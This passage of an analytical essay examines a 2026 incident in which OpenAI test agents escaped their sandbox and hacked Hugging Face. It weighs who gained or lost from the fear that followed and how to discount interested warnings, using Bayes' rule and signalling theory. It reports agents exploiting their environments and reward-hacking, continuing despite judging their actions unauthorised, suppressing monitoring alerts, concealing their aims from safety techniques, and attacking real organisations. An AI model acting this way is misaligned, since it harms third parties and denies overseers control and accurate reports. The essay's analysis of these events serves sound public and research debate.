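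This supports Klonick's complaint that lawmakers overlook what happens inside the companies. Her suggested explanation, that OpenAI's account of the break-in steers regulators towards kill switches, fits less well, because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's first notice and eight days before OpenAI's statement. That statement's awed tone cannot have inspired the text, though it may have helped the bill attract support. On 6 August, Lieu cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass the bill that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

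Another federal proposal, from June, would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, according to ArcaMax. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the proposal defines "catastrophic" as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm to Hugging Face was far below that, so a law meant to catch early warnings would need a much lower reporting threshold.

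### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

A stronger sandbox would have protected Hugging Face in July, but the sandbox's weakness does not explain why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI says agents found ways to access the internet and communicate with each other in training environments, and that it had not enabled either in many of those environments. At least one agent wrote that its actions were arguably unauthorised, and went ahead.

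OpenAI's training may be part of the explanation. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and earned a positive score. Rewards make a behaviour more likely, so OpenAI may have accidentally taught its models that breaking in works.

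This is still an engineering failure for which people at OpenAI are responsible, but it lies in how they made the model, so repairing the package server would not fix it. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz blames "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" as well as failures of alignment and infrastructure.

The distinction matters most outside the test lab. A company can in principle cut a test off from the internet completely. It can't do that to an agent it sells to book flights or fix a customer's software, because the agent needs access to other people's systems to be useful. Strict permissions and monitoring would limit the damage, but customers would still be relying on the agent to follow rules it could break. Those who regard what happened in July as an ordinary failure explain well how the agents got out, but they offer less on how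 to build agents that would not have left when they could.

### Powerful AI and slow institutions

One can stress institutions without playing down the technology. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out an early version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They were rejecting the habit of treating AI as a separate species.

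In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation, STABL, to develop the idea. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They argue that many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and complain that too few other people do.

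Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic but also want to discuss how trials could become faster without becoming unsafe.

They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on messier, open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. AI's recent mathematical proofs fit the pattern, because a computer can check a proof. Hacking fits it too, because an agent soon finds out whether a password works. Their theory therefore doesn't predict slow progress in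 hacking, the skill that mattered in July.

Their emphasis on bottlenecks also applies better to AI's benefits than to its harms. A hospital has to decide to adopt a new system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator before it can benefit from it, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without the company choosing to adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues' answer to this is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when other defences fail. They call it the most neglected protection against AI risks and treat alignment as only one defence among several. Hugging Face showed some resilience when it stopped an attacker it could not identify and replaced the stolen credentials, but it had to do so because of someone else's test. If resilience becomes the main defence, potential victims will pay for much of it unless the law makes developers share the cost. Klonick's liability proposal would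 be one way to do that.

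## Who gains and who loses when an AI incident frightens people

On 10 August 2026, days after OpenAI staff described the Hugging Face break-in at the Black Hat conference, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks reached record highs. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. People who say that fear benefits AI companies usually list what the companies gain from it but not what they lose, and seldom ask what victims, rivals, politicians, campaigners and critics stand to gain.

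### Does fear bring developers money?

A frontier developer could profit from fear in several ways. Customers might buy AI tools to defend themselves against AI attacks, and lawmakers might pass rules that a large company can afford and a small one can't. Worried researchers might want a job where they can make the technology safer. Investors might decide that a dangerous model must be a powerful one. The TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec suggested this last possibility in a discussion that 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarised in Chinese. Her colleague Sean O'Kane objected that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity and suggested to him that companies did not fully understand how their own models behave.

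Anthropic is the obvious company to test this on, because critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". Its warnings did not stop its valuation from rising. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, it suggested that the world might benefit from a coordinated slowdown in AI. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put its value at $965 billion at the time.

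But Anthropic's sales were already growing fast before the public first heard of Claude Mythos, the model behind the company's most alarming warnings, at the end of March 2026. Anthropic's run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by September. Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers hand work to Claude, went from $1 billion a year in November to $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to the investment site InterCapital. Fear of Mythos can't explain that growth, and programmers presumably pay for Claude Code because it saves them time. Fear may have added to sales since March, but the totals can't show how much.

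Anthropic courts business customers by stressing that it takes safety seriously, and its reputation for caution may well win some of them. But those customers are paying for a supplier they trust, and an escape like the one in July would damage that trust.

The evidence that talking about danger helps a company recruit is mixed too. It may attract researchers who want to reduce that danger, but Jacob Coxon shared Anthropic's fears and left the company after four months because of them.

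### Security shares after the Mythos leak

Share prices offer more direct evidence, because investors react to news within hours. On Thursday 26 March, Fortune revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos. A draft blog post, left open to the public, described the model as far ahead of others at hacking. The next day, a fund that holds shares in many security companies fell 4.5%, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell about 6%, and Tenable fell 9%, according to CNBC figures quoted in Thinking A.I.des' *Threat Inflation*.

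Investors sold these shares in March because they thought capable AI might replace ordinary security products, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. If they had mainly expected more attacks, they should have bought the shares, since frightened businesses spend more on protection. The same thing had happened in February without any frightening news. Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for flaws, and CrowdStrike's shares lost nearly 17% in four days, according to the trading site Webull. Investors therefore seem to have sold in March because they feared a new competitor.

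By May investors had changed their minds. CrowdStrike rose 64% that month and Palo Alto Networks 57%, and an analyst quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) said people had realised that Mythos "could create more demand for security". But Zscaler fell 32% in a day after a weak forecast, and more than a third of the 30 companies in one security fund were down for the year. In June, CrowdStrike fell 8% and Palo Alto Networks 3% in the week they reported results. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* quotes an analyst's explanation that many of AI's benefits "take time".

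There is some evidence that fear also changed what customers bought. In July, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that businesses were putting off software purchases to buy servers and storage hardware because they were worried about security. ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Surge Amid IBM's Warning of Spending Shift* (2026) links the worry to Mythos.

Shares in two cybersecurity companies hit record highs in August after a week of conversations at Black Hat, though neither company had announced new results or contracts. The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* points out that these companies sell the fix for the threat that people at their own conference were describing.

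Fear of AI attacks seems to have helped the largest security companies, at least among investors. But CrowdStrike's share price doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI sold more. When the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models from both developers had attacked real targets during its tests, Palo Alto Networks shares rose 4.3% in a morning, according to Barchart, while Democrats in Congress demanded that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic testify.

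Anthropic gained something from the alarm over Mythos. In April it started Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. About 40 more organisations also received access. Some may become larger customers as a result, but Anthropic was keeping its best model off the general market at the time.

### What Anthropic tells investors about danger

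Anthropic's filing for its share sale became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls its list of risks perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that some of its people share this concern. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims.

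The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, while the list in its rival SpaceX's filing takes up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But the list from the computing company Quantinuum is 50,400 words long, so length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is.

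US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves one out. Lawyers therefore list almost every risk, so it would be a mistake to read the warnings as a sales pitch or a forecast.

Anthropic tells investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". This implies that even an accident at OpenAI could cost Anthropic money. A company that thought every scare was good for business would have no reason to believe this, although its lawyers might have included the warning regardless of what the company believed.

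Elsewhere, the same document presents AI's dangers as a reason to invest. The founders write that they started Anthropic "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay thinks that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways the company's main selling point. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic may gain from a general fear of AI as long as people see it as the careful developer, but lose once people fear its own models or the fear leads a government to act.

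### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies can sell abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

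The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to carry out hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and more than a hundred security leaders agreed in an open letter, as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports. Anthropic also disputed that one narrow flaw justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, in remarks quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

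Anthropic, a company famous for warning about its models, now had to persuade the government that one of them, Fable 5, was not especially dangerous. The positions are consistent, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered adequate. But its incentives had reversed, because a warning that may impress investors when it has no consequences hurts the company when an official can use it as grounds for a ban.

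On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a restricted group, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). By then it had lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models. The damage to trust may last longer because, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the episode gave customers abroad a reason not to build their future on American AI.

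It isn't clear how much of this loss came from fear. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the cause "hotly debated". Some people say the administration issued the order because Anthropic had let a South Korean telecoms firm use a powerful version without asking the White House first. Others see the order as part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of War had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two fell out. An analysis in the Harvard Law Review questions whether export law allowed the order. Anthropic's warnings may not have been the reason for the controls, but they made the controls easier for officials to defend.

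### What the break-in cost OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

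Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of roughly 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe about $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted one for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the practices he objects to and to change how it works. Such orders could cost more than the fines because they could slow down every later model.

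OpenAI said California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some losses came much earlier. In July, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the break-in. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, took this as evidence against the marketing theory, since a pause hurts a company's products and profits. He noted that Altman hadn't said which models were affected, and said he would withdraw the point if OpenAI turned out to have needed the break anyway. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Altman was also in Washington that week to press for the speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model. A frightened government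 was an obstacle to that rollout, whatever investors thought of the incident.

Bonta also has interests, since he holds elected office and his case is stronger if the attack looks like carelessness rather than a surprise that any developer might have had. Other prosecutors have described the incident inaccurately. When a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that the company had "released" an experimental model. The research prototype that did most of the hacking was never released, and OpenAI's failure was that it got out during a test.

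### How Hugging Face and Nvidia used the incident

Hugging Face was the victim, and it handled the publicity well. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a wave of AI hacking would normally hurt a company that hosts such models. But Hugging Face emphasized that commercial models had refused to help it investigate and that an open Chinese model had done the work.

Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further and, by Alexander's account, shared posts saying that the Chinese model had made a "heroic stand" against OpenAI's. In fact the model read the logs afterwards and helped explain what the intruder had done, but it did not fight off the attack or identify who was behind it. Alexander thinks the heroic version survived partly because it also suited OpenAI, since a story with a heroic defender sounds less damaging than one in which OpenAI's agents simply took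 what they wanted.

Delangue also called for radical transparency and $100 million, evidently from OpenAI, to help Hugging Face's users build "powerful cyber defenses with the best open and closed models". A victim can reasonably ask for compensation, and better defences would help many other people, but the money would also pay for work on the platform Delangue runs. Hugging Face also lost from the incident, because it had to tell its customers that an intruder had reached five customer datasets, and its staff had to repair the damage.

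Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, lost nothing in the break-in. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, that promised to share open security tools. Casey Newton, in Platformer, called the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. At the time, the US government was considering sanctions on Chinese developers that could have cut American companies off from many of the best open models. Nvidia had also organised a public letter arguing that open models strengthen defences against cyberattacks.

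The letter's signatories conceded that once a model is public, nobody can recall it or easily trace modified copies. This seriously weakens the argument from Hugging Face's experience. An open model helped one victim read its logs, but an open model as good at hacking as Mythos would also be available to every attacker. Commercial models had refused to help partly because the Trump administration had made the companies limit what their models could do in cybersecurity. The government could fix that by letting trusted defenders use those models with fewer restrictions.

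OpenAI had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, but it signed Nvidia's letter after the letter came out. Anthropic did not sign. It has lobbied for some restrictions on open models, but Dario Amodei said the company was not seeking to ban them as a category.

### Who wants to regulate whom?

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller companies. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

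The laws politicians proposed after the break-in do not support the accusation very well. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to very large AI companies, so it would burden Anthropic and spare start-ups. The export controls fell on Anthropic alone. The accusation is stronger for open models, which compete with Claude at a much lower price. Fear of hacking is the best argument for restricting these models, and Anthropic would gain if that fear led lawmakers to do so.

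Anthropic objects when rivals train their models on Claude's answers. In July, Sacks replied that the company itself trains on other people's writing without paying for it. "The hypocrisy is breathtaking," he wrote. His complaint about copyright may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether open models are dangerous. Sacks also speaks for an administration that was fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and he has as much reason to play down the company's warnings as Anthropic has to repeat them.

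### Safety groups, critics and journalists

Organisations that campaign on AI safety depend on donors, and an incident that matches their forecasts is probably their best possible fundraising material. In November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. They ask for court orders in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), so they are likely to gain influence and publicity more than money.

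Their opening pages show how an advocate can make a record sound worse. They write that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar "loss of control" events. That total includes unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, which is serious, but also an AI getting round a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. The total also rises when companies search their old logs, so it can grow quickly in a month when agents behave no worse than before.

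Alexander has close ties to this movement. He works with AIFP, a group that forecasts the path to superintelligence, and he was delighted when employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Even so, he repeated the awkward theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and used safety groups as figureheads to make it look like a grassroots effort, and he gave this about a 30% chance. If it is true, the companies may have sincerely wanted a slowdown while also benefiting from one that bound their competitors.

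Newton has disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. It isn't obvious which way this should bias him. The break-in embarrassed Anthropic's main rival, and public concern about AI danger helps Anthropic's image, but the regulation he wants could cost Anthropic money. His remark that Nvidia's alliance was mostly lobbying seems correct to me, but it would also have pleased Anthropic, given its quarrel with supporters of open models.

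Critics of the industry can have something at stake even without a personal tie. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*, so it would be awkward for them if the technology turned out to be as powerful as its makers fear. Columnists and newsletter writers need readers, and confidently dismissing an incident can attract as many as confidently raising an alarm. The most accurate account of the break-in in late July was that much remained unknown, but that account was probably the least likely to attract readers.

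### Why companies have reason to keep quiet

OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Bonta's complaint. It had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public. The two counts may not use exactly the same definition, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the known cases were still private four months after the most famous one. OpenAI might argue that many of those were minor.

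This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such stories are good advertising. If each one made OpenAI's models look impressive, the company chose not to publicize 50 more that would have done the same.

Companies have reason to stay silent about an incident because the company that discloses it suffers most of the harm from disclosure, while much of the benefit goes to others. Other developers learn which flaw to fix and potential victims learn what to look for, but the company that disclosed the incident is the one that gets sued. Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that had never looked for such behaviour would have had nothing to publish about it, leaving him less to quote.

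Beth Barnes of METR made a similar point in July about the test that led to the break-in. She praised OpenAI for measuring what its models could do without their usual refusals. She said the company could easily have skipped the test and reported that its models had no worrying hacking ability. Some companies will stop running such tests if the public punishes them for what they find.

The incidents that become public are therefore an unusual selection. Outsiders hear about cases where a victim noticed, as Hugging Face did, where an employee talked to a reporter, where an investigator had the power to ask, or where the company didn't mind publishing. In an invented example, 20 of 80 incidents made a model look brilliant and the other 60 only made its developer look careless. If the company published 15 of the brilliant cases and 12 of the careless ones, the model would look brilliant in more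 than half of the incidents readers saw, when the true share was a quarter. A company could mislead people about its models this way without publishing anything false.

Which incidents companies disclose also changes over time. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases in the weeks after the break-in, when OpenAI was already taking most of the criticism and an admission probably did them less damage. A sudden run of disclosures can therefore mean that companies have become more willing to talk, even if agents are escaping no more often than before.

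### How to measure the net effect

A study of whether fear benefits AI developers would need to begin with a list of alarming events whose timing the developer did not choose, such as a leak or a victim's announcement, because a company that picks the date can schedule it for the same week as a new product or good results. The Mythos leak and Hugging Face's first notice would qualify, but Project Glasswing would not.

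Researchers would then compare what happened with what would probably have happened anyway. For share prices, they usually estimate how much of a company's rise or fall came from the wider market and subtract it. CrowdStrike rose 6.2% after the Glasswing announcement, but Inshorts' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership* mentions news of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran the same night. If the market had risen 3% on the ceasefire, and CrowdStrike normally moved 1.2 times as much as the market, the ceasefire would account for 3.6 points of its gain, leaving 2.6 to explain.

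Orders would be a better measure than share prices. Developers know how many contracts they signed and lost each week, how much customers used their models, and how many people applied for jobs. Researchers could compare those figures with the trend before each event and subtract legal costs, fines and the revenue lost to delayed releases from any gain. They should do the same for competitors, since an accident at OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic or frighten them away from both.

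Even good sales data could not show whether buyers were responding to a model's danger or its ability, because a report like the one about Mythos describes both. Separating the two would take an experiment. Researchers could give people who buy software for businesses the same accurate description of what a model can do, and tell a randomly chosen half that it had also escaped from a test and attacked another company. Each buyer would then decide how much of a real budget to spend on the model. The researchers could repeat the experiment with professional investors, who would decide how much to spend on a stake in the company.

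Investors and customers might well react differently, because only customers would have to trust the model with their passwords. If the story of the escape made investors willing to pay more but led customers to spend less, the incident could help a developer that was still raising money while hurting one that depended on sales.

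## How far a speaker's interest should lower belief in a warning

Almost everyone who described the Hugging Face break-in had something to gain from how the public understood it. Dismissing them all would have left a reader with almost no sources, but the reader would have been easy to mislead without taking those interests into account. We can be fairly exact about how much a speaker's interest should matter.

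### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

Suppose a man selling umbrellas outside a station says it is about to rain. He profits if people believe him, but his profit has no effect on the weather. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim false because of its source. When the argument points to the speaker's circumstances, such as his job or shares, they call it a circumstantial ad hominem. An example is "OpenAI needs investors, so its story about escaped agents is untrue."

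The umbrella seller's word still deserves less weight than a stranger's because of his motive. If he predicts rain every morning, we learn nothing about today from his prediction. But his motive is no reason to expect sunshine, and it stops mattering once we can look at the sky. Similarly, anyone who could check that the credentials OpenAI found matched the ones Hugging Face had replaced didn't need to trust either company on that point.

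### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed speaker advising a listener whose aims differ somewhat from hers. They found that the speaker's reports are vague but still useful, because she reveals the range in which the truth lies but not the exact value. The closer the speaker's and listener's aims are, the more she can convey.

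The economist Wolitzky gives a numerical example in *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT teaching notes. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The listener wants to guess it exactly, while the speaker, who knows it, wants the guess to be 3/16 too high. If the listener believed every report, a speaker who saw 0 would say 1/4, since that is closer to the 3/16 she wants. The listener therefore can't trust exact reports. But the speaker may still honestly report whether the truth is in the lower or upper half, because a false "upper" could push the guess higher than she wants. Whether she does depends on how likely each value is.

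By the same reasoning, a company that wants its incident to sound slightly more impressive than it was can still tell us whether the incident was minor or serious. Finer distinctions, such as whether its models' skill was "advanced" or "state-of-the-art", deserve less trust.

Cheap talk can be worthless when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. If a company only wants investors to buy, they may learn nothing from its claim that "our model is powerful." Even then, the speaker can be believable about details that don't affect what she wants. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two products wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. Buyers can believe her when she says which is better, and this raises her chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, OpenAI may want to impress investors, but it has little reason to lie about which package server its agents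 escaped through.

### Costly signals and damaging admissions

A costly signal is an act that is believable because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) for employers who can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a degree adds $100,000 to a person's lifetime pay. Finishing it costs an able student $60,000 in money and effort, and a weaker student $140,000. Only the able student gains by enrolling, so the degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing.

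Employers learn something from the degree because it costs the two students different amounts. If it cost both $60,000, both would enrol and employers would learn nothing. People often forget this when they call a company sincere because it did something expensive. They also need to show that the same act would have cost an insincere company more or benefited it less.

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. Its brief distinguishes public commitments that are embarrassing to break, costs that a company pays at the start, costs that it will have to pay later, and initial costs that it may win back. A public commitment is a weak signal if the company can drop it with little consequence. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains that one of Anthropic's binding commitments was in force when the company was worth $183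 billion and gone by the time it was worth $380 billion. The article stops short of calling Anthropic's warnings marketing, I think rightly, because a timeline can't show intent. A record of dropped promises is still a good reason to discount the next one, whatever the company intended.

US courts rely on a related idea. They usually exclude second-hand statements but make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, explained that the exception assumes people don't make false statements that harm themselves. It added that judges often have to examine closely the circumstances and exactly what the person said.

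The Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) that judges must apply this test to each remark separately. A suspect who admits to carrying drugs may also lie about who owned them, and the admission doesn't make the lie more believable.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another firm's servers while it was running them with reduced safeguards. This admission deserves a good deal of trust because it exposed the company to lawsuits. The same statement credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models, so the praise needs support from other evidence.

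Even when a speaker gives up a lot to make a statement, the sacrifice mainly shows that the speaker believes it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which is good evidence that he meant his warning but much weaker evidence that he was right.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

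These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has had a severe incident. The chance that the company would announce one is 60% if it has had one and 20% if it hasn't, perhaps because it exaggerates something minor. The announcement is therefore three times as likely if the incident is real.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 incidents would be real and 800 would not. The company would announce 120 of the real ones and 160 of the others. So 120 of the 280 announcements would be true, and the reader's belief should rise from 20% to about 43%.

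If a speaker with nothing to gain would announce an incident that wasn't real only 2% of the time, there would be 120 true announcements and 16 false ones, and belief would rise to 88%. In this example, the company's motive halves the reader's confidence, but the reader should still believe the claim more than before the company spoke.

If the company would say the same thing whether or not the claim is true, belief stays at 20%. It falls below 20% only if the company is more likely to make the announcement when the claim is false. Swapping the two probabilities gives 40 true announcements and 480 false ones, so belief drops to about 8%.

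A company's warning could be evidence against the danger it describes if lawyers silenced companies after real disasters while companies with trivial incidents boasted about them. That isn't absurd, since companies have many reasons to keep quiet. But anyone who concludes that a warning is probably false because the company profits from it is assuming this pattern, usually without giving evidence.

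Next, a victim reports the same incident. Suppose victims report half of the real incidents that the company announced and 5% of the false ones, so a report is ten times as likely if the incident is real. That leaves 60 real incidents and 8 false ones, which raises belief from 43% to about 88%.

### When two reports count as one

Multiplying the odds by ten is correct only if, among cases the company has already announced, the victim's report is ten times as likely when the incident is real as when it isn't. If the victim just repeats what the company told it, its report is equally likely either way, and belief stays at 43%. If the victim has some evidence of its own but relies heavily on the company, its report might be only twice as likely when the incident is real, which would raise belief to 60%.

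Hugging Face's notice of 16 July was independent of OpenAI's account, because the company worked from its own logs and didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The accounts that followed in late July were less independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's help probably made the reconstruction more accurate, as each company had records the other lacked. But it also means that the reconstruction and OpenAI's own update that week aren't two independent sources.

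### What the report to the police supports

Hugging Face also said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Such a report is close to Spence's ideal signal, because an honest victim loses little by going to the police, while a company that invents a crime risks prosecution. The German blogger Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes a post on X pointing out that, for the stunt theory to be true, either Hugging Face lied to the police or OpenAI thought it was good business to give another company grounds to accuse it of a felony.

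The victim, Hugging Face, spoke first and called the police. That is very strong evidence that the break-in happened, but it doesn't support the story's other three claims. Hugging Face would have called the police whether the agents or a person had chosen the target, and whether the methods were new or old. A police report also isn't evidence of whether later attacks will be worse.

### What OpenAI's training pause supports

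Soon after the break-in, Sam Altman told the podcast Invest Like the Best that it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to the news site Forkast. He also said that OpenAI had paused training. Unlike the remark about his feelings, a pause costs money. Forkast notes that in 2023 he dismissed a public letter calling for a pause, saying it missed most of the technical nuance.

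OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that for two weeks the company had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

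The pause is further evidence that the break-in happened, as Scott Alexander argued in July, and the August details mostly bear him out.

The pause is far less useful for deciding whether the models or the people running them were to blame. OpenAI would have needed to stop and repair its network whether it feared its models or thought its staff had left too many gaps in its security. The pause is about equally likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the agents' abilities were new.

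The pause gives some support to the forecast of worse to come, but only as evidence of what OpenAI believes. The company kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause ended, and its second reason for slowing down was that an upcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might be good enough at hacking to trigger a halt required by OpenAI's safety policy. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So OpenAI paused partly in response to the break-in and partly to follow its existing policy.

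OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total cost. It estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay may have cost more, but it was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon.

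OpenAI may also have recovered some of the money it lost by pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had just insisted it didn't need to slow down. A pause could make OpenAI look more responsible than Anthropic. In CSET's terms, the pause was an initial cost that OpenAI could hope to recover, which makes it a weaker signal than a permanent loss.

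### What Anthropic's search supports

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. These involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500.

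Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. That makes the admission a believable statement against the company's interest.

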